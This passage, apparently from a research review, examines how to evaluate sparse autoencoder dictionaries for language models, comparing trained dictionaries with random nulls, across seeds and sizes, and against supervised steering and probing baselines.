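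The calculation asks whether a decoder direction could reach a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true one. A direction can learn a lot without getting that close. Let u be the random starting direction and v a true feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The soft-frozen decoder is allowed to learn

w = 0.8u + 0.6v

This vector has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with u, so it satisfies the constraint. Its similarity with v is 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in Gemma's activation space.

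The team's results depend on how far the decoder directions can move during training. They repeated the experiment with tighter limits on this movement, and their fully frozen and fully trained dictionaries are the two extremes. The second column gives the maximum similarity a decoder direction can reach with a feature that was initially at right angles to it.

| Minimum similarity to random start | Possible similarity to such a feature | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
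|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 43% | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 69% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 73% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Allowing the directions to move slightly, to a similarity of 0.95, raised causal editing from 0.56 to 0.68. Most of the soft-frozen dictionary's success on this test therefore came from learning rather than from its random starting directions. The table also supports part of the team's criticism, because causal editing hardly improved between a limit of 0.90 and no limit, so the score can't be used to distinguish a direction that has reached its target from one that has moved only part of the way.

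The team chose the limit of 0.8 after watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After a tenth of the training, the SAE explained 82% of the variance, close to its final 86%, but its decoder directions still had similarities of around 0.8 with their starting points. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when dictionaries are trained with limited compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries from different training runs is within 1.5% of what random directions would give. Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that the directions have stopped changing. But the early similarities don't show where the directions end up when training finishes.

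### Choosing the right null for each test

Sparse probing and explanation scoring both test the encoder and don't use the decoder direction. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn from real activations, although it has to work with the random decoder during training. The soft-frozen BatchTopK dictionary's average explanation score of 0.88 suggests that a label can fit well even when the decoder direction is partly random, but not that a random encoder would do as well.

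The frozen encoder is a better null for these tests, and its explanation scores were much lower. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the trained dictionary averaged 0.90. Explanation scores can therefore be used to distinguish a trained encoder from a random one, at least on average.

Even so, 30% is a lot for random directions. Some of the features had plausible descriptions, such as words for kindness and other positive traits. Texts with related meanings tend to have similar activations in Gemma. A random direction with a high threshold picks out the activations that lie furthest along it, and these may come from related texts. Among 73,728 directions, some will pick out related texts by luck. Sparse probing benefits from this luck because it searches the whole dictionary for the best feature for each concept. Korznikov and colleagues likewise conclude that dictionary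 size alone can inflate these scores.

Causal editing needs a different baseline, about 0.5, because its score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first part and about 1 on the second. The team's Llama results include an accidental test of this baseline. One frozen dictionary had evidently collapsed, since it explained none of the variance and its sparse probing accuracy was exactly 0.500. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained dictionary.

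In that layer, and in layer 19 of Gemma, all the dictionaries scored between 0.48 and 0.54. The null dictionaries came close to the trained ones in these two layers mainly because none of the edits worked well. In layer 12 of Gemma, where editing did work, the completely frozen decoder scored 0.55 and the trained dictionary 0.72, a large difference relative to a baseline of 0.5.

Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a rejection of SAEs. They recommend training all three null dictionaries alongside any new design and reporting the gap separately for each test. They tested only SAEs and don't claim that the same gaps would appear for transcoders.

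### Small gaps and hidden minorities

Whether a gap of 0.03 matters depends on how noisy the test is. Chanin ran standard tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds and calculated the smallest reliable difference between two single runs. That difference was 0.016 for explanation scores and 0.035 for sparse probing with one feature. By that standard, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 on explanation scores is probably real, while the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing could be noise. Korznikov and colleagues used a different SAE, so these thresholds are only a guide. Retraining a dictionary also adds variation.

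A trained dictionary can also contain a minority of good features that barely raise its average score. Suppose a null dictionary's features score 0.87 on average. If 90% of the trained dictionary's features did no better than that and the other 10% had perfect scores, its overall average would be only 0.883. A large dictionary could therefore contain thousands of good features even if its average is only slightly higher than the null dictionary's. But researchers who pick out one of these features still need to compare its score with the best scores in a null dictionary, because searching that dictionary would also turn up some high scores.

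Whether trained features appear to have larger effects than random ones can even depend on how researchers measure the effect. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, removed features from Gemma 2 2B one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The rarest tenth of a trained dictionary's features had effects about a third smaller than those of equally rare features in a random dictionary. Noël also divided each effect by the size of the change made to the activation, which compares effects for changes of equal size. By this measure, the trained features had effects about two thirds larger. Both differences were statistically significant.

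Researchers also usually measure a feature's effect at the token where it is most active, and that token depends on the dictionary. Noël trained six dictionaries from the same random start, two of them soft-frozen. In comparisons between two dictionaries, a feature was most active on the same token in both only 13.9% of the time. Much of the apparent disagreement about which features mattered disappeared when Noël measured all six dictionaries at shared tokens. To compare a dictionary fairly with a null dictionary, researchers should therefore measure both at the same tokens.

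Null dictionaries can expose a test that is too easy, but a test may also measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin built a perfect dictionary for artificial data, with the true directions and exact activations. On one standard test, which removes features linked to a misleading correlation, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect dictionary. Sparse probing did better, and its scores generally rose with the similarity between learned and true directions. But on tasks involving a single true feature, a probe with 16 dictionary features was over 99% accurate for almost every SAE, even though the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions was only 0.56–0.79. The probe therefore could not distinguish fairly good dictionaries from better ones on these tasks.

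### A naming test that random directions usually fail

In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) found that random directions did much worse than trained features. Shen used an SAE with 65,536 features for Llama 3.1 8B to study descriptions of clinical trials. The null was an untrained random dictionary of the same size. For both dictionaries, Shen kept the 24 most active features at each token and fitted a simple classifier that selected 162 features to predict whether a trial would be completed.

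The random directions predicted completion almost as well as the SAE features, with a balanced accuracy of 62.9% against 64.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The dictionaries differed more when Shen tested whether the selected features could be named. One language model proposed a name for each feature from examples, and another, given only the name, had to tell ten new passages where the feature was active from ten where it wasn't. To pass, it could make at most three mistakes. Random guessing would pass about once in 780 attempts.

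In the standard version, the active passages were the ones where the feature was strongest. In the harder version, Shen drew them evenly from weak to strong activity.

| Task and test | SAE features that passed | Random directions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Trial completion, standard | 46% | 20% |
| Trial completion, harder | 25% | 4% |
| Sample size, standard | 38% | 16% |
| Sample size, harder | 16% | 7% |

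The harder test probably works because it catches names that fit only the passages where a feature is most active. For example, a random direction's strongest passages might all mention pregnancy, while its weaker ones mention allergies or kidney disease. The name "pregnancy" would pass the standard test. But if only five of the ten active passages in the harder test mentioned pregnancy, the second model would miss the other five and fail. A vague name such as "medical text" would not help, because all the passages, active or not, came from trial descriptions.

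The harder test distinguished SAE features from random directions better than the standard test did on only one of the two tasks. On the completion task, SAE features were 2.3 times as likely as random directions to pass the standard test and about six times as likely to pass the harder one. On the sample-size task, predicting how many people a trial would enrol, they were about 2.3 times as likely to pass either test.

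A more serious flaw in the comparison is that the classifier for the SAE could choose only from about 1,500 features whose names had already passed an earlier naming test, while the classifier for the random dictionary chose from 38,115 unscreened directions. Only 16% of the SAE features that Shen originally named had passed that test. Shen used new passages for the later tests, but features that have passed one naming test are more likely to pass another. The gap between 25% and 4% therefore reflects both how the dictionary was trained and how its features were selected.

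Another part of the study avoids this problem. Experts had marked 167 attributes, such as pregnancy and alcohol abuse, in the eligibility rules of 1,000 trials. For each attribute, Shen searched each full dictionary for the feature that best detected it in half of the trials, then tested that feature on the other half. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. SAE features scored above 0.5 for 58 attributes, compared with 19 for random directions. Because both dictionaries had the same number of features and people supplied the correct answers, this is better evidence that training made the features correspond more closely to clinical concepts.

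Shen's random dictionary was also a weaker baseline than those of Korznikov and colleagues, which all had some trained parts. A dictionary with a frozen decoder and a trained encoder might have done much better on both the naming test and the expert labels. To separate the effect of the harder test from that of the weaker baseline, researchers would have to run the harder test on partly frozen dictionaries, without screening the features first.

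## Is a second dictionary independent evidence?

When a second dictionary contains the same feature as the first, the match is almost never luck. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, there is less than a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance that a random direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a given one. But the match could come from the network, the texts or the training method, and it would support the claim that the feature is one of the network's own units only if it came from the network.

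The significance of a match depends on how much the two dictionaries have in common. A new random seed changes only the starting values, new training texts change the examples, and a new size changes how many features the dictionary can hold. A new architecture, such as JumpReLU instead of TopK, changes the rule for which features are active. A new objective changes the target, as when a transcoder predicts an MLP's output. Even then, both dictionaries describe the network's activity as a sum of a few directions.

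### Different random seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP of Pythia 160M. They received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting values.

Features have no natural order, so the researchers had to match the features of one SAE to those of the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so shared features can still differ noticeably.

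The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Many unshared features had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.865, but its similarity to the feature it was paired with in the other SAE was only 0.10.

Two training runs return different sets of features, so either the network's activity doesn't divide into a single set of units, or training doesn't reliably find that set, or both. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to the loss function, which has many local optima where training can settle. Unique units might still exist, but we can't assume that a given dictionary contains them.

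Two dictionaries could also both be correct but incomplete. If the network had about 78,000 units and each SAE found a random 32,768 of them, any two SAEs would share about 42% of their features. The chance that eight further runs would all miss a given feature would then be 0.58⁸, or about 1%. But when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Evidently, the runs found some features repeatedly and others almost never. The rarest features were the least likely to recur, so each SAE may still be finding a few of a very large number of rare units.

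### Stable features and stable planes

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* extends the comparison to 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. The team matched only decoder directions, a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8%.

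As a group, however, the unstable features occupied nearly the same region of activation space in every run. One explanation is that the network uses a plane in which no direction is special, so each SAE learns different axes for it. The team tested this idea on artificial data with 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 reliably, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The team doesn't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

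The team also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, so using the same architecture, objective and texts was not enough to produce matching dictionaries. This is good evidence that stable features reflect something the network learned in training. It doesn't show that each stable feature is a unit, because a trained network's activations could contain strong patterns that later layers never use separately.

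Stability also depends on the design of the SAE, and the design whose runs agree most is not necessarily the most accurate. ReLU SAEs trained with the ordinary sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs with similar sparsity. JumpReLU SAEs also had fewer unstable features than TopK SAEs, but TopK SAEs recovered far more of the known features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

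### Changing the training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one BatchTopK design on Gemma 2 2B, the SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reference on reconstruction and several standard tests. But by Paulo and Belrose's definition, it shared only 2% of its features with the reference. The share rose to 17% with 25 million tokens and 29% with 50 million. Two dictionaries can therefore perform similarly even when most of their features differ.

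Agreement was much higher on a weaker measure. For 67% of the features in the smallest run, the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner in the reference, regardless of how similar the two features were. Some of this agreement may come from shared starting values. The paper lists three matched pairs from another SAE design, and in two of them the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries. With independent starting values, the chance of this for any one pair would be at most about 1 in 16,000. One of these two pairs had an average similarity below 0.2, and its features had quite different descriptions, the word "average" in one dictionary and mathematical formatting in the other.

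Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about an earlier study that matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. They learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in the public collection that the study used had started from the same seed, so the shared seed probably produced some of the matches.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compared SAEs trained on different collections of text. They studied two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. The SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their directions, though some of the collections overlapped. As a baseline, the team used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. PCA directions matched at most 15% of the time, so the team argues that similar data can't explain all the agreement between SAEs.

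PCA is a weak baseline for this purpose. When several directions have nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can rotate the PCA directions so far that they no longer match. SAEs trained on a randomised embedding model would be a better comparison.

### Canonical units and dictionary size

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided further). They tested the last two properties by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

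To test completeness, they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If a feature improves the reconstruction, it supplies information the smaller SAE lacked. If it worsens the reconstruction, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Features unlike anything in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete as well as less detailed.

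*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests whether features are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for Einstein into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. This shows that the feature can be divided, but not that the network builds it from those parts, because the second SAE, like the first, is trained to represent its inputs as sparse sums.

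The team's example of coloured shapes shows why dictionary size matters. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square using two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so it uses only "blue square". Both describe every object perfectly, but training favours the larger one because its descriptions are sparser, even though the network has no "blue square" unit.

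Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. In their embedding models, about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. Some broad features, including one for words beginning with "a", disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones. This stopped happening when the team let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest ones, so the sparsity limit had probably caused it.

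### When the objective forces agreement

Agreement between different architectures would be stronger evidence than agreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose compared how consistent each architecture was across its own seeds, as did *Unstable Features*, but this doesn't show how often one architecture finds another's features. Different architectures can also make the same mistake if they reward sparsity in a similar way.

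In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves that in a dictionary that is optimal under the standard loss, no feature is active only when another feature is active. This is a problem if the network itself has a general feature and a more specific one that depends on it.

Suppose a network represents base64, a way of writing data as text, with a direction p of length 1. When the data are ordinary characters, it adds a perpendicular direction c, also of length 1. One dictionary contains p and c. Another contains p and the combined direction (p + c)/√2. Both reconstruct the activations exactly, but they have different sparsity penalties:

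| Text | Activation | Penalty with p and c | Penalty with p and (p + c)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 for other data | p | 1 | 1 |
| Base64 for ordinary characters | p + c | 2 | 1.41 |

Training favours the second dictionary, in which the feature for p is inactive on ordinary characters even though the network uses p there. Every run that reaches the lower loss will have this error, so the runs will agree. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, so its training doesn't favour combining p and c if the limit on active features leaves room for both. This fits what Peng and colleagues found when they loosened the limit.

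Changing the objective can expose such problems. For example, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT licence.

### When is a sparse dictionary unique?

Peng and colleagues prove that a sparse dictionary is unique under certain conditions. Suppose every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features from a dictionary of M. Suppose also that every combination of K features occurs, with enough variation in their strengths, and that the features are distinct enough not to nearly cancel one another. Then no other dictionary of M features can describe every activation using at most K at a time, and no dictionary of any size can do so using fewer than K. A dictionary with even one feature fewer than M would sometimes need at least 2K features to describe an activation, which is 60 if K is 30.

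The coloured shapes don't meet these conditions, because no object is both red and blue. Concepts in language may not meet them either, since some never occur together. The theorem also allows larger dictionaries that use K features at a time. It applies only to exact descriptions, whereas trained SAEs always leave some error. Peng and colleagues don't treat the theorem as proof that such units exist, and they note that a reader might take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the assumption that activations are sparse sums.

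Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a related result that allows for small errors. They also show that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and still disagree about which features are active. Take a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activation (1.4, 1.4). Two different pairs of features rebuild it exactly:

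1.4 × (1, 0) + 1.4 × (0, 1) = (1.4, 1.4)

(0.6, 0.8) + (0.8, 0.6) = (1.4, 1.4)

In one experiment, TopK SAEs trained on Pythia 160M with different seeds had matched feature directions with an average similarity of 0.81. But only about 40% of the features active in either SAE on a given input were active in both. Two researchers could therefore have similar lists of features and still draw different attribution graphs for the same prompt.

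Nelson and colleagues changed the SAE's design to bring it closer to their theorem's conditions. On the simpler of their two artificial data sets, this raised the overlap between active features to 99.7%. On Pythia, the same design had the lowest reconstruction error but an overlap of only 37.5%, slightly worse than the ordinary SAE. The team suspects a training problem, but it is also possible that Pythia's activations are not sparse sums of the kind the theorem requires.

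### How a shared method inflates agreement

Psychologists face a similar problem when two honesty questionnaires agree, because the agreement may come partly from people who give flattering answers to any questionnaire. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, recommended measuring several traits with several methods. They treated agreement between similar methods as a sign of reliability, and agreement between very different methods as a sign of validity. Scores for unrelated traits should also not agree just because they come from the same method.

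In an invented example, two SAEs with different seeds learn features for deception and sarcasm from novels. Both concepts often occur in dialogue there, so the features also respond to quotation marks. In each feature, 36% of the variation in activity comes from the concept, 36% from quotation marks and 28% from noise. A probe trained on labelled emails also gets 36% of its variation from the concept, but another 36% comes from a different bias, such as email length. If all these influences are independent, the correlation between two measurements is the share of variation they have in common.

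| | Two SAEs | An SAE and a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Different concepts | 0.36 | 0 |

The two SAEs seem to agree well about deception, but half of the correlation comes from quotation marks. Training a third SAE with a different seed would give 0.72 again. The lower left cell shows the problem, because the deception feature in one SAE should not correlate with the sarcasm feature in the other. Researchers who report that two dictionaries agree on a feature could also report how strongly that feature correlates with features for other concepts.

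### Fifteen dictionaries for a galaxy model

The choice of dictionary can also change the conclusion of an experiment. AION-1 is a model trained on astronomical survey data. Its inputs can include a mask, which marks where the survey's software detected an object. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) moved the mask by 25 pixels without changing the image. The model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness typically changed by 79%.

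Kendiukhov then tried to restore the estimate by adding a direction to the model's activations. One direction was built from each of fifteen SAEs, which varied in size, sparsity and seed, using the features whose activity differed most between correct and displaced masks. These directions restored between 26.0% and 74.7% of the lost brightness, compared with 13.4% for a random direction of the same length.

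A simpler method, which needs no dictionary, subtracts the average activation with displaced masks from the average with correct masks and adds the difference. This restored 64.3%, and only two of the fifteen SAEs restored more. The table shows how much the results for the nine SAEs with 32 active features depended on the training run.

| Features in the SAE | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
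| 2,048 | 62.8% | 63.9% | 45.5% |
| 8,192 | 31.5% | 26.0% | 34.2% |
| 32,768 | 54.2% | 69.7% | 52.2% |

A researcher who had trained only the largest SAE with seed 1 would have concluded that dictionaries beat the simple method, while any of the other eight SAEs would have led to the opposite conclusion. Reconstruction error would not have revealed the discrepancy, because it was the same for all three of the smallest SAEs. Some of the variation may not be due to the seed, since training on Kendiukhov's hardware gave slightly different results even with a fixed seed. The study also covers only one layer and selected features by their activity instead of their effects.

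In all fifteen SAEs, the directions affect the brightness estimate more than random directions do, although random directions are a weak control. The size of the effect differs between SAEs.

### Different but equally valid?

Many researchers don't regard disagreement between dictionaries as an error. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, and describes the low similarity between seeds (about 0.35) as a sign of "different but equally valid decompositions". It also reports that its measure of causal localisation was stable across separately trained networks, but this doesn't show that different SAEs for the same network would lead to the same conclusions.

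Paulo and Belrose likewise regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide activation space, not as a complete list of the features a model uses. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Zhang and Wang add that whether a dictionary has too many or too few features depends on the level of detail an explanation needs. Two dictionaries with different levels of detail can both be accurate.

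This defends claims about labels and effects well, but it requires giving up the uniqueness claim, because a network's own units would not depend on which dictionary a researcher preferred.

Nelson and colleagues reject the defence for research that aims to find a model's true mechanism, arguing that if two SAEs suggest different mechanisms, both can't be correct. This is right when the two descriptions make conflicting predictions, for example about what will happen if a researcher removes an intermediate step. But both can be correct if one is a more detailed version of the other, or if each dictionary has found a different part of the mechanism.

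Stitching can help separate these cases. If a group of narrow features can replace a broad one without making the reconstruction worse, the dictionaries may differ only in their level of detail. If adding a feature from one dictionary to the other improves the reconstruction, the second dictionary was missing something. Neither result shows which features the network uses, because stitching measures only how well the dictionaries reconstruct its activations.

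## What evidence comes from outside the dictionary?

Seed comparisons and stitching use one dictionary to judge another. Researchers can also bring in evidence that would exist even if nobody had trained a dictionary. It can enter a test in four places:

- The hypothesis: researchers write down what the feature should do before they look at its activity on the test data.
- The intervention: they swap real activations between two prompts instead of pushing along a decoder direction.
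- The measurement: they look at the model's behaviour, or at labels that people wrote without seeing the dictionary.
- The rival: they compare the feature with a prompt, or with a direction learned from labelled examples, to see what the dictionary adds.

Few experiments do all four, so it matters what each one still takes from the dictionary.

### Swapping activations between prompts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a dictionary by hand for a single task and used it as a standard for evaluating SAEs. In the task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads that perform this task. The team described each prompt by three attributes relevant to those heads: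 the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

Their supervised dictionary has one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for "Mary" as the answer is

u(Mary) = average activation when the answer is Mary − average activation over all prompts

An activation is then roughly the overall average plus three such vectors. To change the answer from Mary to Mike, the team replaces the activation a with

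a − u(Mary) + u(Mike)

The standard for success comes from the network. The team runs the same prompt with Mike in place of Mary, copies the real activations from that run into the original one, and records the model's prediction. An edit succeeds if it leads to the same prediction. The supervised edits succeeded more than 80% of the time. For the repeated name, this success rate is weak evidence because leaving the activations alone often gave the same prediction.

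The SAEs had to reach the same target. For each prompt, an algorithm chose a few features to remove or add, without using their labels, so that the edited activation came as close as possible to the real one from the second prompt. Editing up to six features in SAEs trained on the task's own prompts could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer. SAEs trained on ordinary web text often needed 32 features or more to have a clear effect. They did no better than SAEs with frozen random decoder directions, although the frozen ones had the advantage of encoders trained on the task's prompts.

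The team had not tuned its SAEs carefully. Better-trained SAEs, trained on the task's prompts, later closed most of the gap with the supervised dictionary, using edits that changed only two features. Researchers chose those SAEs partly by how closely their edits reproduced the target activations, so selection may account for some of the improvement. The later result also doesn't cover SAEs trained on ordinary text, which people normally use.

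Because the team knew the attributes, they could also see what the SAEs had missed. In one attention head, removing either name changed the model's preference between the two names by about the same amount. But across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs found features for many of the answer names and very few of the repeated ones. The vectors for the answer names were slightly longer, and when the team shrank them, SAEs found more of the repeated names. An SAE can therefore miss something the network uses because a slightly stronger signal is present in the same activation.

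Like SAEs, the supervised dictionary still assumes that an activation is a sum of directions. It also relies on three attributes that people chose. Makelov and colleagues tried other sets of attributes, which did no better, but a network might divide the task in a way that nobody thought to try.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar test for facts among the eight it runs on more than 200 SAEs. This is the causal editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used on null dictionaries, in which an edit makes a model place Paris in Japan. The right answers come from geography, but the edit is made with the dictionary's own features, and a training step chooses which features to transfer by how well they produce those answers. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs but did better on this test and on several others with outside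 labels.

### Whole activations and single directions

Swapping a whole activation is safer than swapping only its component along one direction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes how the narrower swap can go wrong.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 for singular nouns and 1 for plural ones, but no later part of the network reads it. The second is always 0 on real text, and the output depends on it alone. A researcher takes a singular prompt, with activation (−1, 0), and a plural one, with activation (1, 0), and transfers the component along the direction (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the activations is (2, 0), and its component along that direction is (1, 1), so the edited activation is

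(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate has changed from 0 to 1, so the output changes too. The researcher might conclude that the network uses this direction to represent plurals, although the output never depends on plurals in normal operation. Swapping the whole activation gives (1, 0) and correctly leaves the output unchanged.

Swapping the whole activation doesn't identify which part of it mattered, so researchers still need narrower interventions. But they can check those interventions against the whole swap. If changing a single direction has an effect that swapping the whole activation does not, the narrower intervention has probably opened a hidden pathway, as steering sometimes does.

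### Rival methods for steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of supervised direction in two sizes of Gemma 2. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published labels of SAE features. For each concept, they used GPT-4o mini to write texts that expressed it, and gave the supervised methods 144 examples, half with the concept and half without. The simplest of these methods, difference in means, subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. Kendiukhov used the same method on the galaxy model.

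The benchmark has two parts. In the detection part, a method must recognise the concept in new texts, some of which use a related word in a different sense. The score is the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing. In the steering part, the model answers ordinary instructions while researchers push it towards the concept. A language model scores the answers from 0 to 2 on concept, instruction and fluency together, as in Wang and colleagues' comparison of 90 SAEs.

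| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
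| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Poor feature labels explain most of the SAEs' weakness at detection. When the team ignored the published feature labels and picked the feature that best separated the labelled examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. The detection test was fairly easy, since a method that only counted words scored 0.914.

The linear probe's results are a reason not to treat supervised directions as ground truth. The probe was among the best methods for detection but steered worse than the SAE features. A supervised direction, like an SAE feature, may detect a concept well and still steer badly.

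Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated SAEs. Wu and colleagues, who built AxBench, had themselves attributed at least part of the SAEs' poor results to the feature labels. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced those labels with the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. They measured how often each SAE feature for Gemma 2 9B was active within each post and matched features to tags. They left out tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features with low output scores on Arad and colleagues' measure, and kept the 50 best matches.

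Steering with tags from several of the sites came close to LoRA's score in AxBench, though prompting still did better. A random sample of features with their published labels did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had found. In one example, the team amplified a feature matched to "alcohol" and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking.

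This is good evidence for the features' labels and effects, because the users who wrote the tags had no contact with the dictionary. The features also steered nearly as well when the team stopped filtering them by output score, so the result doesn't depend on picking features already known to change the output.

The steering result is weaker evidence that SAEs match fine-tuning. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the SAE scores come from simple topics that were also easier for prompting. The team also steered with the best matches from a large dictionary, so the result applies to selected features rather than typical ones. They could not steer well with public SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B.

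Lamsiyah and colleagues report another large gap on a benchmark for controlling the language of Llama 3.1 8B's answers. A difference in means calculated from the activations scored 84.5, and one calculated from SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods worked at different layers, so the SAE may not be the only reason for the gap.

Most of these rivals share assumptions with SAEs. A difference in means is a single direction, and steering with it assumes that adding a direction is a sensible way to change a concept. Prompting doesn't need that assumption, but its high score doesn't show what the network's units are, because a network could use an SAE feature all the time and still respond better to a plain request than to steering with that feature.

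### Probing on new data

If SAE features correspond to concepts, they might help researchers recognise a concept from few examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 data sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. It compared SAE probes, which used the 16 or 128 features whose activity differed most between the two answers, with five standard classifiers that used Gemma 2 9B's activations directly.

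When many methods are compared on many data sets, an SAE probe will sometimes come first by luck. For each data set, the team therefore picked the method that did best on validation data and then measured its accuracy on separate test data. They did this once with only the standard methods and once with SAE probes added. With SAE probes available, they picked one for 14 of the 113 data sets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no meaningful gain when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other.

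The team tried to explain why an earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE probes. In their tests, SAE probes that used only the last token of a text beat the standard methods on 2.2% of data sets. Taking each feature's highest activity across the text raised this to 19.6%. The figure fell to 8.7% when the team also gave the standard methods a good way to combine tokens, so much of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

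*Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that its newer design made only marginal gains over older SAEs on the same 113 data sets. Null dictionaries also do fairly well at probing. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' tests, probes using five features reached an accuracy of 0.87 with a trained dictionary and 0.78 with one that had a frozen random decoder.

Testing one feature on translated text showed that its label was too broad, which more English sentences would not have revealed. The feature appeared to detect mentions of living rooms, and it separated English sentences containing the phrase "living room" from other English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the same sentences, the AUROC fell to 0.64. When the team translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French one.

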